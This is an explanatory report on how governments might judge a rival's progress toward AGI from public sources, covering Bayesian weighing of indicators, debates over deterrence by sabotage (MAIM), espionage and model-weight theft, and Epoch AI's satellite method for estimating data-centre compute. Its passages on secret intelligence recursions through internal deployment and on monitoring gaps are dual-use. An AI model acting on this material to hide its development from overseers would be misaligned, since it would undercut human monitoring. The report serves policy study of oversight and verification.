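# Judging a Rival's Progress Towards AGI from Public Sources, and the Risk of Driving States to Espionage

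## What open-source intelligence is and what it would have to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Several companies have said they intend to build one. Most of the leading developers work in the United States or China, whose governments see each other as competitors in AI. A government that fears its rival may reach AGI first wants to know how far the rival has come and what its leaders intend. It can learn some of this from material that anyone may read or buy, such as research papers, released models, satellite images, official plans and company accounts. When that material reveals too little, the government has a reason to spy. If the rival discovers the spying, it has a reason to publish less, which leaves outsiders with even less public material.

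Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is intelligence drawn from lawfully obtainable material. The term is unrelated to open-source software. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, gives the official US definition in *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*: intelligence that comes exclusively from publicly or commercially available information and that meets a specific intelligence need. Commercially available information includes expensive satellite pictures and trade databases. Because the definition requires a specific need, papers on machine learning become intelligence only when someone uses them to answer a particular question.

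Clandestine collection means obtaining information that its holder keeps secret, by recruiting agents, intercepting communications or breaking into computers. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, gives the example of an American officer who recruits a foreign scientist to share secrets from a nuclear weapons laboratory. But overt collectors such as military attachés do most human intelligence work, according to ODNI's *What is Intelligence?* Signals intelligence comes from intercepted transmissions. Cyber intrusion is not one of ODNI's six disciplines, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, lists it together with signals intelligence.

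A spy can report what an AI laboratory's chief scientist said at a meeting, intercepted messages can reveal an order for chips, and an intruder can copy training records or the model itself. Someone who relies on public sources gets none of this directly, but can show the evidence to anyone and loses little if the rival finds out. Satellite imagery can be a secret or a public source, because governments fly secret satellites and companies sell pictures from theirs.

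Verification, unlike open-source intelligence, needs the rival's consent, because it uses agreed methods to check that a party is doing what it has declared or promised. People who design verification have produced much of the technical writing on finding hidden AI projects. Their estimates of what a satellite can detect also apply to an observer without an agreement, though that observer cannot send inspectors to settle a doubtful case.

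### Status and intention

An observer needs to learn two things about a rival state or company. The first is its AGI status, which is how close it is to AGI, counting systems it has built but not released. The second is its intention, which is what its leaders aim to build and how they would use it.

*Infinite Potential*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes a crisis exercise that shows the difference between intention and status. Participants first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a US$200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. This was news about intention, and it left open whether the programme would work. In the next turn, a leading American company announced that it had crossed a performance threshold which it claimed represents AGI. This was a claim about status, but the company was asking for government support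 at the time, which is a reason to want the test results as well as the announcement.

Status is a fact about machines and the people who run them. Chips draw power, training runs take months, and a finished model passes a test or fails it. Intention exists in minds and documents, and leaders can change it in an afternoon. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's research on probability, discusses the public assurances Soviet leaders gave in the summer of 1962 that their military aid to Cuba was defensive. He argues that even an analyst who believed the assurances could not have taken them as a permanent commitment, because governments reconsider, and so evidence about current policy loses value as it ages. Evidence about a data centre loses value more slowly, because the building is usually still there a year later.

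AGI status is still hard to observe. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with nuclear forces, where outsiders could count missiles. Progress in AI sits in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. The hardest part to see is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, before release or without any release. A country's intentions, such as China's, are also hard to judge, because companies do much of the most advanced work and may follow timetables that their governments do not share.

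### How the definition of AGI changes the answer

A claim that a rival "has AGI" means very little unless the reader knows which definition applies. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists several in its briefing *AGI*. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Other definitions are based on economic effects, such as US$100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10% a year. METR itself uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months.

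Each of these requires different evidence. Company accounts could settle the profit test, and national statistics the growth test, but only after the event. A secret government project without customers would fail both, even if it had the most capable system in the world. For METR's version, the watcher would need to see the system complete long projects, which a developer can keep entirely in-house.

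Cognitive definitions of AGI require test results as evidence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard, divides cognition into ten domains and averages the scores. On that scale GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, reached 57%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging because a high score in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage would average 90%, which sounds close to AGI, but would score zero under a rule that counts only the weakest domain. Two analysts with the same test results could therefore give their governments opposite assessments of a rival's progress.

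The choice of human comparison has a similar effect. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, says that no clear framework for measuring progress exists and proposes one with ten cognitive faculties. It would rank each system's scores against those of a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Beating the median adult in all ten faculties is much easier than reaching the 99th percentile in all ten, and a government might reasonably worry about either. The paper also says that the result depends on the harness, meaning the instructions, tools and other software around a model. So an outsider who obtains the model without the harness may rate it too low.

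AGI's emergence may be neither discrete nor observable, as the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, acknowledges in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). It recommends that the United States track inputs and key performance thresholds. That seems more workable than judging whether a rival "has AGI", a threshold that can be moved after the evidence has come in. A watcher can at least look for evidence that a rival's system completes month-long research projects.

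### The public sources

An indicator is something observable whose presence or absence makes a hypothesis about the rival more or less likely. The main public sources supply very different kinds of indicators.

| Public source | What it bears on | Question it serves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and patents | Research directions, methods, who works with whom | Both | Results the developer keeps back; whether a method works at scale |
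| Job advertisements | Skills in demand, new sites, new projects | Both | Whether anyone took the job; recruitment by private approach |
| Procurement notices | What public bodies buy, sometimes for what purpose | Both | Secret contracts and most private purchases |
| Company filings and permits | Spending, ownership, construction, power supply | Mostly status | Firms with few reporting duties; what the chips are running |
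| Satellite images | Data centres, chip plants, power and cooling equipment | Status | Whether a site serves AI, and which model |
| Released models | A minimum for what the developer can do | Status | Stronger systems in internal deployment |
| Plans and speeches | Declared aims, budgets, priorities | Intention | Sincerity, secret orders, later changes of mind |

Outsiders can learn much more from some released models than from others. If the developer publishes a model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model, outsiders can run it on their own machines and test it as they like. If the model is closed, they can only send it questions through the developer's service.

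Analysts get most from these sources in combination. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how Epoch AI, a research organisation, catalogues large AI data centres by using public sources and earlier research to find candidate sites, then confirming the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. Scientific literature has been used as a source for longer. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency systematically collects and analyses published science to help check that states keep their nuclear commitments. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has tried something similar for AI. According to the summary of its report *China's Cognitive AI Research*, its analysts read hundreds of Chinese and English papers and concluded that China is moving toward broadly capable AI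 as a matter of state policy. The study covered only research modelled on human cognition, and CSET called it a one-off effort seeking a sponsor.

### From observation to intention

None of the sources in the table shows a rival's AGI status as a whole. A watcher might start with a commercial satellite photograph of a large new building with heavy cooling equipment. From that observation, the watcher has to infer the rival's inputs, then its capability, and then what its leaders mean to do.

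Inferring a rival's inputs from satellite pictures can fail at the first step, which is identifying the right buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellites as a feasible way to spot data centres under construction, but unlikely to separate AI data centres from others. Even telling a data centre from another industrial building may be hard, with cooling as the best clue. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They also report that the sites Epoch AI had located housed 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch was looking only for large facilities, so a thorough search would find more, but the figure gives some idea of how much a careful public catalogue can miss.

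If the building does hold AI chips, the watcher knows something about compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI, which engineers often count in floating-point operations (FLOP). But the chips may be serving customers rather than training anything new. Capability also depends on algorithms and data, and Scher observes that chips and data centres are the only input with a notable physical footprint. He cites an estimate by Barnett that developers arrived at around half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Satellites cannot detect so few chips. A developer can also save effort through distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs.

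The January 2025 release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed how this gap can distort an assessment. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) says R1 showed American and Chinese capabilities to be far closer than many had anticipated, and concludes that hardware comparisons alone do not capture the competition. Compute is still of some use as a guide. Scher also reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project at the frontier would still need large experiments, which are easier to see.

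The last step, from capability to intention, is the weakest. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or help an army attack someone else's. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describe the civilian and military uses of AI as deeply integrated and often functionally identical. Plans and speeches address intention directly, but they can mislead, as Zlotnick shows with the Cuban crisis. In 1962 President Kennedy warned publicly against Soviet missiles in Cuba. An analyst reasoning mechanically would have counted the warnings as evidence that missiles were coming, because a president is more likely to give such warnings when missiles are on the way. But Kennedy gave them in the hope of keeping the missiles out. American speeches about a Chinese race to AGI are a similarly poor guide to what Beijing was already doing, and they may well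 change what it does.

Each step adds doubt. A watcher who is 80% sure of each of the three steps, assuming the one before it holds, should be only about 51% sure of the conclusion (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### What silence is worth

Sometimes an analyst observes that something has stopped. During the Second World War, a Soviet physicist noticed that American work on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals. An analyst today might notice that a rival's best AI researchers no longer publish.

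How much weight an indicator deserves depends on its diagnostic value, which is how much more likely the indicator is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book of articles first written for CIA analysts, illustrates this with a fever in its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause one. The chapter adds that expected evidence may be missing because the event did not happen, it left nothing to observe, someone is concealing it, or nobody looked.

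Zlotnick calculates the odds of a hypothesis after a new piece of evidence by multiplying the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose there is a 10% prior probability that a rival has a secret AGI project, and that the rival's leading researchers would stop publishing with probability 0.8 if the project exists and 0.2 if it does not. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them. The prior odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so if the researchers stop publishing, the odds become 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. The probability has roughly tripled, but it is still more likely than not that no project exists.

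Now suppose commercial secrecy spreads, so that researchers without any secret project stop publishing with probability 0.6, because their employers do not want competitors to copy them. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. The odds become 4 to 27, and the probability rises only to about 13%. The same observation is now much weaker evidence. Continued publication is also less reassuring. If the researchers keep publishing, the probability drops from 10% to just under 3% in the first case, but only to about 5% in the second.

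Zlotnick calls the mechanism behind this the problem of the catch-all hypothesis. "No secret project" covers both a rival whose laboratories are as open as ever and one whose companies have become secretive for business reasons. Once the analyst knows that the companies have become secretive, silence is nearly as likely without a project as with one, and the likelihood ratio approaches 1. Zlotnick's own example is a large country that moves troops to a small neighbour's border after months of threats. By then the analyst already expects extreme pressure short of invasion, so the troop movement hardly changes the odds of an invasion.

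The prior matters as much as the ratio, and public sources do not supply the prior. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expects a version limited to computer-based work by the end of 2027. Analysts with such different expectations are unlikely to all start at 10%. One who started at 30% would reach 63% after the silence in the first case, and could fairly tell a minister that a secret project probably exists.

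### False alarms and missed warnings

A false alarm means concluding that a rival is close to AGI when it is not, and a missed warning means failing to notice when it is. The numbers from the silence example show the trade-off between the two.

Among 1,000 hypothetical situations like the one above, 100 involve a secret project and 900 do not. A watcher who raises the alarm whenever researchers fall silent catches 80 of the projects, misses 20 and raises 180 false alarms. Under commercial secrecy, the same rule still misses 20 but raises 540 false alarms. Changing the threshold for raising the alarm reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the watcher also has a second, independent sign, as reliable as silence was before commercial secrecy spread. In the more open world, requiring both signs cuts false alarms from 180 to 36 but increases missed projects from 20 to 36. Raising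 the alarm on either sign cuts missed projects to 4 but increases false alarms to 324.

Better evidence can reduce both missed projects and false alarms. If the watcher has three independent signs, each as reliable as silence, and raises an alarm whenever at least two appear, he misses about 10 projects and raises about 94 false alarms, fewer of each than with silence alone. But independent signs are hard to find in public sources. A single secrecy policy can stop a company's papers, reduce its job advertisements and delay its model releases, and the three changes then amount to only one sign.

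Practice offers little help in setting the threshold. Zlotnick points out that in warning problems the status quo usually continues, so an analyst who never raises the alarm will have an excellent record until a threat is real. The consequences of error are also unequal and disputed. A missed warning could leave a government unprepared for a rival's decisive advantage. Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AGI whether or not it is true, so a false alarm could prompt a preventive attack. A government that will accept neither risk needs evidence that a company's ordinary secrecy does not distort. The US government has ordered its agencies to collect intelligence on foreign AI projects, and is not looking for that evidence in public sources alone.

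## Three views on how far public sources can be relied on

Writers disagree on whether spying on a rival's AI projects is necessary and whether it is wise. Some think a government can learn most of what it needs from public sources if it pays enough people to read them (the open-source view). Others think it can answer the decisive questions only by spying (the secret-collection view). Still others think spying makes matters worse and states should agree on what to reveal to each other (the agreed-disclosure view). Few people hold just one of these views, and the best-known case for spying also includes a recommendation for inspections.

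### The open-source view

William Hannas was the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China before he became lead analyst at CSET. He and his colleague Huey-Meei Chang argue that a government can follow foreign science by reading what scientists publish. Even a secretive country has some reason to keep publishing, because if it hides its research it loses the outside checks that catch poor or fake work and has less to offer foreign collaborators.

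Hannas, Chang and colleagues have tried this on China. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* describes their method. They searched journal databases using Chinese and English terms, and experts removed the irrelevant papers. They then searched again using the authors, institutions and funding codes from the papers they had kept, which can double the number of papers found. The search left them with 850 papers. The work needs people who know both the language and the field. English-language journals print Chinese names in the Latin alphabet, often with only an initial for the given name, and the team could not recover the original characters for 30% of the first authors in those journals.

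They think the United States is badly placed to do this at scale, and they make the case by comparing it with China. In a 2021 study for CSET, Hannas and Chang traced China's open-source monitoring of foreign science back to statutes of 1958 and put its workforce at about 100,000. CSET's *Open Source Intelligence for S&T Analysis* gives a figure of more than 60,000, perhaps because it leaves out the field operatives included in the larger number. By their account, the system helped China develop nuclear weapons, and China still turns to open sources first. American agencies treat them as an aid to secret reporting and have neglected them since the end of the Cold War, although many people regard the old Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign media, as a major asset of that period. The comparison is inexact because the Chinese system's staff also work on transferring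 foreign technology to China.

Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues, in *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, propose an independent body along the lines of the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research. They want it outside the intelligence community because the law governing intelligence agencies makes it hard for them to share what they find, or to compare foreign capabilities with American ones. A government worried about a race would want that comparison. CSET has built a small piece of such a system, a prototype "watchboard" for recording, and possibly forecasting, events in Chinese AI, which it released with *China's Advanced AI Research*.

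The large version does not seem to have followed. In December 2025, Hannas, Chang and colleagues still complained in CSET's *China's Embodied AI* that a few analysts who read Chinese, plus the occasional goodwill visit, give only "a fractional view" of China's progress. So the United States has not yet tested part of the open-source view at full scale.

Congress has shown some interest in open-source work. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), the House Intelligence Committee's bill for the 2027 fiscal year would require the Director of National Intelligence to report how much money and how many staff the agencies devote to it. The House had put larger reforms into the previous year's bill, but the final version left them out. The new provisions would still leave the work inside the intelligence agencies, which Chhabra and colleagues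 oppose. The bill would also enforce limits on what sensitive imagery satellite companies under government contract may show the public, according to the committee's summary.

Hannas and Chang also argue that agreements to regulate AI that rest on trust depend on open access to scientific papers. CSET calls such agreements "sterile" without it. They think a government that cannot judge a rival from public sources will very probably try to steal the same information "and more". The rival will then hide more of its science. Their example of how secrecy misleads is the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief of the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. One example from another technology is weak evidence for a prediction about AI, but the mechanism is plausible, and it gives even a government that does not care about scientific openness a reason to keep its journals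 accessible.

Hannas and Chang acknowledge that publications may not give the full picture, because states do not usually share strategic research. Their team also could not get the full text of Chinese theses, which seemed from their titles to be richer in relevant work than the journals. They describe open-source information as a vital supplement to secret assessments, which still leaves a large role for espionage. Their strongest claim is that public sources can show what a country's scientists are working on, where, and how seriously. The claim applies much less to a finished system that a company has kept secret.

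### The secret-collection view

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that runs entirely without people, as the event to fear. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. No journal will report that a laboratory has started such a recursion. Suppose a developer has one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and makes 10,000 copies of it. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

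Such a recursion would take place entirely through internal deployment. The developer would have no product to release and good reason to keep quiet. The machines could stay in the same data centres and use about as much power as before. The best evidence would be internal test results, messages between staff, and how much of the research people were still doing themselves. This is the main argument for secret collection, and it applies even if neither China nor the United States is unusually closed.

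Hendrycks and colleagues build a theory of deterrence on this. A recursion might lead to superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The state that built it could dominate its rivals if it kept control, and would endanger everyone if it didn't. Because either outcome threatens rivals, Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage the project before it is finished, and a state that knows this should see little point in trying. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and claim that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

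Their ladder of escalation starts with espionage against a developer's internal messages, its employees' devices and its buildings. Covert sabotage comes next, for example by an insider who tampers with training data or a hacker who spoils a training run. Above that are open cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants, then physical attacks on them, and then threats to targets unrelated to AI.

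The higher steps depend on what the spies find. Before a state sabotages anything, it needs to know what to hit and whether to hit anything at all, since most data centres run ordinary services for customers. Espionage also provides some deterrence itself, because a state that assumes its laboratories are full of foreign spies cannot count on finishing a secret project. Hendrycks and colleagues think the spying would be fairly easy. They write that an undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the workplace messaging service, would be enough at most companies.

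They accept that some work on AI can be seen from outside. One of their objections to an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence is that satellites would easily spot it. They also don't want states to rely on spies indefinitely. They list verification beside espionage as a way to make MAIM more stable, and they want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. The strict secret-collection view, that only spying can answer the decisive questions, goes further than they do and fits their account best in the period before any inspections exist.

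The U.S. has taken a step in this direction. The federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July, includes a recommendation to "Prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may matter for national security. The recommendation appears in a list of actions on AI adoption and assigns the work jointly to the intelligence community, the Department of Energy, the National Security Council, the White House science office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models. It does not mention methods, but CAISI usually tests models that outsiders can obtain, so the plan is probably for agencies to use both secret and public sources.

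Outsiders can't easily tell how far Congress has followed this up. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes eleven sections on AI, none of which orders collection on foreign frontier projects. One would set up a three-year pilot in which the National Security Agency shares intelligence on threats with American AI developers. Another would require a risk assessment before the government licenses exports of AI technology. Senator Warner's office (2026) says, in general terms, that the bill provides resources to expand foreign intelligence collection against American adversaries. The House bill would pay for intelligence agencies to make more use of frontier AI models themselves.

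The omissions in the eleven sections prove little, because the committee put its detailed budget in a classified annex. The administration's request of US$81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program in 2027 is public, but the published report doesn't show how much of that pays for watching Chinese laboratories. A Chinese analyst therefore has to judge American intentions from a recommendation and the total amount requested.

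### The agreed-disclosure view

Jason Ross Arnold accepts much of the reasoning behind MAIM but doubts that the two sides can see each other well enough for it to work. He describes four problems in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits.

One risk is that states may watch chips and data centres but miss advances in algorithms, and he too cites DeepSeek's R1 as an example. States could also see a race where there is none. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, American analysts might mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence.

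Fast progress could also undermine MAIM, which depends on a period when a rival's breakthrough is visible but not yet complete. If that period shrank to almost nothing, a frightened government would have to choose between waiting for better information and attacking on what it has. Each side would know that the other faces the same choice, which gives both a motive to attack first.

Suppose a government puts its loss from a rival's breakthrough at L and its loss from attacking, including retaliation, at C, and that an attack would certainly work. If the probability of a breakthrough is p, attacking looks better than waiting whenever p × L is greater than C, or p is greater than C/L. If L is 20 times C, the government attacks at any probability above 5%. With a starting estimate of 10%, it would attack without any new evidence, and would hold back only if new evidence lowered the estimate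 to 5% or less.

Suppose the good news is that the rival's leading researchers are still publishing. With the made-up likelihoods used earlier for silent researchers, this lowers the estimate from 10% to just under 3% when companies are otherwise open, so the government holds back. When commercial secrecy is common, the estimate falls only to about 5.3%, so the government attacks. Real governments are more cautious than this formula implies, and no attack is certain to work. But the example shows why the agreed-disclosure view puts so much weight on reassurance, since a spy who finds no secret project may have looked in the wrong place, while a rival that wants to be believed can give access to the relevant sites.

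The third problem Arnold raises is that development is scattered. He counts at least a dozen laboratories working on frontier models in the United States, some with several sites, and a few more in allied European countries. The American laboratories are easier targets because their security is lax. Chinese companies often publish their models for anyone to run, but they have close ties to the state and are probably much harder to infiltrate. Two governments that both practised MAIM could therefore have very different views of each other.

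The problem most relevant to espionage is that spying to monitor a rival is hard to tell from spying to steal. An intruder who can read a laboratory's messages about its latest test results can usually also read how its researchers got them. Taking the model itself would be the most valuable theft and also the best way to measure the model, since the thief could then run any test he liked. Hendrycks and colleagues place theft of a model's parameters on the same step of their ladder as covert sabotage, one above espionage. But the break-in that lets a spy watch may also let him take the parameters or damage the training run, and a victim who finds the breach has to guess which he came for.

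Arnold expects the victims of spying to respond with secrecy, counter-espionage and perhaps disinformation that makes their progress look slower than it is. This leaves the watcher with less information, which is also harder to trust. Hannas and Chang predict much the same spiral, but think it would begin with closed journals rather than spying.

These objections make a case for agreed disclosure because an inspection can be narrower than a break-in. Two governments could agree on a question, such as whether a site is training a new frontier model, and on a way to answer it that reveals nothing else. An intruder would have no reason to limit the search to that question. Arnold does not argue for agreed disclosure, though. He wants to repair MAIM with a longer list of things to watch and clear thresholds for action.

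*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticises the thresholds. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for an international moratorium on frontier AI. The essay lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the "red line" that a rival must not cross. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden outcome without crossing the line, the other side must be able to monitor the line, and the parties must be able to say clearly where it is.

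An intelligence recursion does badly on all three. Once a rival has AI systems that could carry one out, there may be very little time to react. Companies are also automating their research gradually, and no single step seems to cross a line. Drawing the line earlier, at the capabilities that make a recursion possible, does not help much, because a model that is good at ordinary programming is also useful for AI research. Developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a model considerably more capable after its main training. A foreign government has to judge these capabilities from a distance, using whatever its spies overhear.

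The essay also argues that the plan to demand inspections is circular. A state is supposed to obtain transparency by threatening sabotage if its rival crosses the red line, but it needs that transparency to know whether the rival has crossed the line. It could threaten other targets that it can see, such as ordinary data centres or sites unconnected with AI, but that would look like blackmail, and nobody should take at face value what a rival discloses under blackmail. MIRI would draw the lines much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. These are easier to monitor, but the world would get some of the benefits of advanced AI later.

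### The reply from MAIM's defenders

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to several critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) agree with Arnold that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. But they think these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They also expect spying to continue either way, because intelligence agencies regard watching a rival's AI projects as their job even when the stakes are low. On this view, the useful question is how to make a world with widespread spying less dangerous.

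Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. This comparison only partly supports their argument, because everybody notices when a power grid goes down and only the response is uncertain, whereas a state watching for a recursion may not know that anything has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja do concede that a threat to attack a rival for reaching "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone.

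They answer the circle by arguing that cooperation can grow out of deterrence. States begin with what they can do alone, which is to spy and prepare sabotage, and the danger this creates gives them a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. This breaks the circle if the spies can see enough at the start, so the argument assumes much of what Arnold and MIRI dispute. But it does identify a real weakness in the agreed-disclosure view, which doesn't easily explain why a state that is ahead would let inspectors in if it could refuse without consequences.

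The reply hardly addresses the difference between monitoring and stealing. It comes closest when it says that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Theft appears there almost as a way of preventing war, but a company that has just lost its best model and that company's government are unlikely to see it that way.

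Hendrycks and Khoja also propose a test of a rival's intentions. If it fortifies its AI projects, refuses demands for transparency and ignores milder forms of pressure, others will have "ample confirmation" that it is belligerent. The three signs together are stronger evidence than fortification alone, but each has an innocent explanation. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself urges states to protect their models from terrorists and other rogue actors, and much of that protection would also keep out a foreign intelligence service. A peaceful state might refuse inspections because it fears that the inspectors will steal. Hendrycks and Khoja do not estimate how often peaceful states would behave this way.

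### Where the views part

Hannas and Chang can find out what a country's scientists are working on, but that isn't enough to measure how capable the country's best system is. Hendrycks and colleagues think capability can be measured from inside the laboratory. MIRI is less sure, because even developers misjudge their own models, and would rather monitor chips. If outsiders can estimate a developer's computing power and the strength of its models reasonably well, states have reason to spy only on what the developer holds back.

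**Can public sources reveal intentions?** The open-source view relies on agreement between what a government announces and what its scientists then publish. Hendrycks and Khoja look at how a rival reacts to pressure, and Arnold warns that the rival may be lying. A spy could settle some arguments by obtaining a secret plan, but could not learn of a decision that the leaders have yet to make.

Hannas and Chang think that closing off published research leads to more spying, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect agencies to spy in any case. Both could be partly right if states always spy but do so more when journals close. The disagreement matters in practice because a government that expects its rival to spy just as much either way has less to gain from leaving its research open.

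**Does knowing more make a race safer?** MAIM works only if each side can see enough to trust that it could stop the other in time. Arnold fears that a partial view will lead to the attack that MAIM is meant to prevent. Even an accurate view could lead to an attack. A nervous government has a reason to slow down if an analyst reports that its rival is years behind, but it may have a reason to strike if the analyst correctly reports that the rival is six months ahead.

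## Estimating a rival's computing power from outside

Chips need buildings, electricity and cooling, so outsiders can estimate a rival's computing power more easily than its algorithms or its plans. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes each step in estimating the number of chips from satellite images, and gives the errors. In December 2026, Epoch estimated that its catalogue of data centres covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten had earlier put coverage at 15% of frontier chips. Public coverage has therefore grown quickly, although most of the catalogued sites are American.

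### From a photograph to megawatts

The search for a site usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a post on social media. When Epoch's researchers read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They compared the likely buildings they found with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. Cooling units with fans stand around the building or on its roof, backup generators stand in a row beside it, and a substation connects it to the grid. In China a plain rectangular building often covers the substation, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

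Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. An analyst with a sharp enough picture (30 cm per pixel or finer) counts the units and fans, then calculates:

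IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that reaches the computers. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's peak power to its IT power. Epoch normally sets this ratio at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

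At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and used its model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Permits also help outsiders estimate a data centre's power. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the power of each. Companies often buy enough backup to run the whole site, though the largest AI sites increasingly have much less. Permits for gas turbines may include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Epoch had six estimates of the power per building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, including some based on substations, turbines, cooling equipment and chips. They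 ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be as much as double or as little as half what Epoch's model estimates, depending on how the operator runs the unit. Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact, and elsewhere they fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as one calculated from a known number of chips. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch tuned it on the same reference data. A further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

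Those margins assume that the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. Epoch once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans, yet can house tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips.

### From megawatts to training compute

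Epoch estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by servers and the network. If nobody has revealed the chip type, Epoch infers it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

A site that draws 300 megawatts would hold 200,000 accelerators (chips specialised for AI) if each accounted for 1.5 kilowatts, including overhead. The 1.5-kilowatt figure is a reasonable round number because Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI puts a data centre's total draw at roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

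Suppose also that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second. In a real training run, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they might achieve 40% of that speed, a share that engineers call utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

An outside observer usually doesn't know the utilisation, how long the run lasted or how many of the chips it used. Different plausible values for these change the estimated total a good deal.

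| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Duration | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
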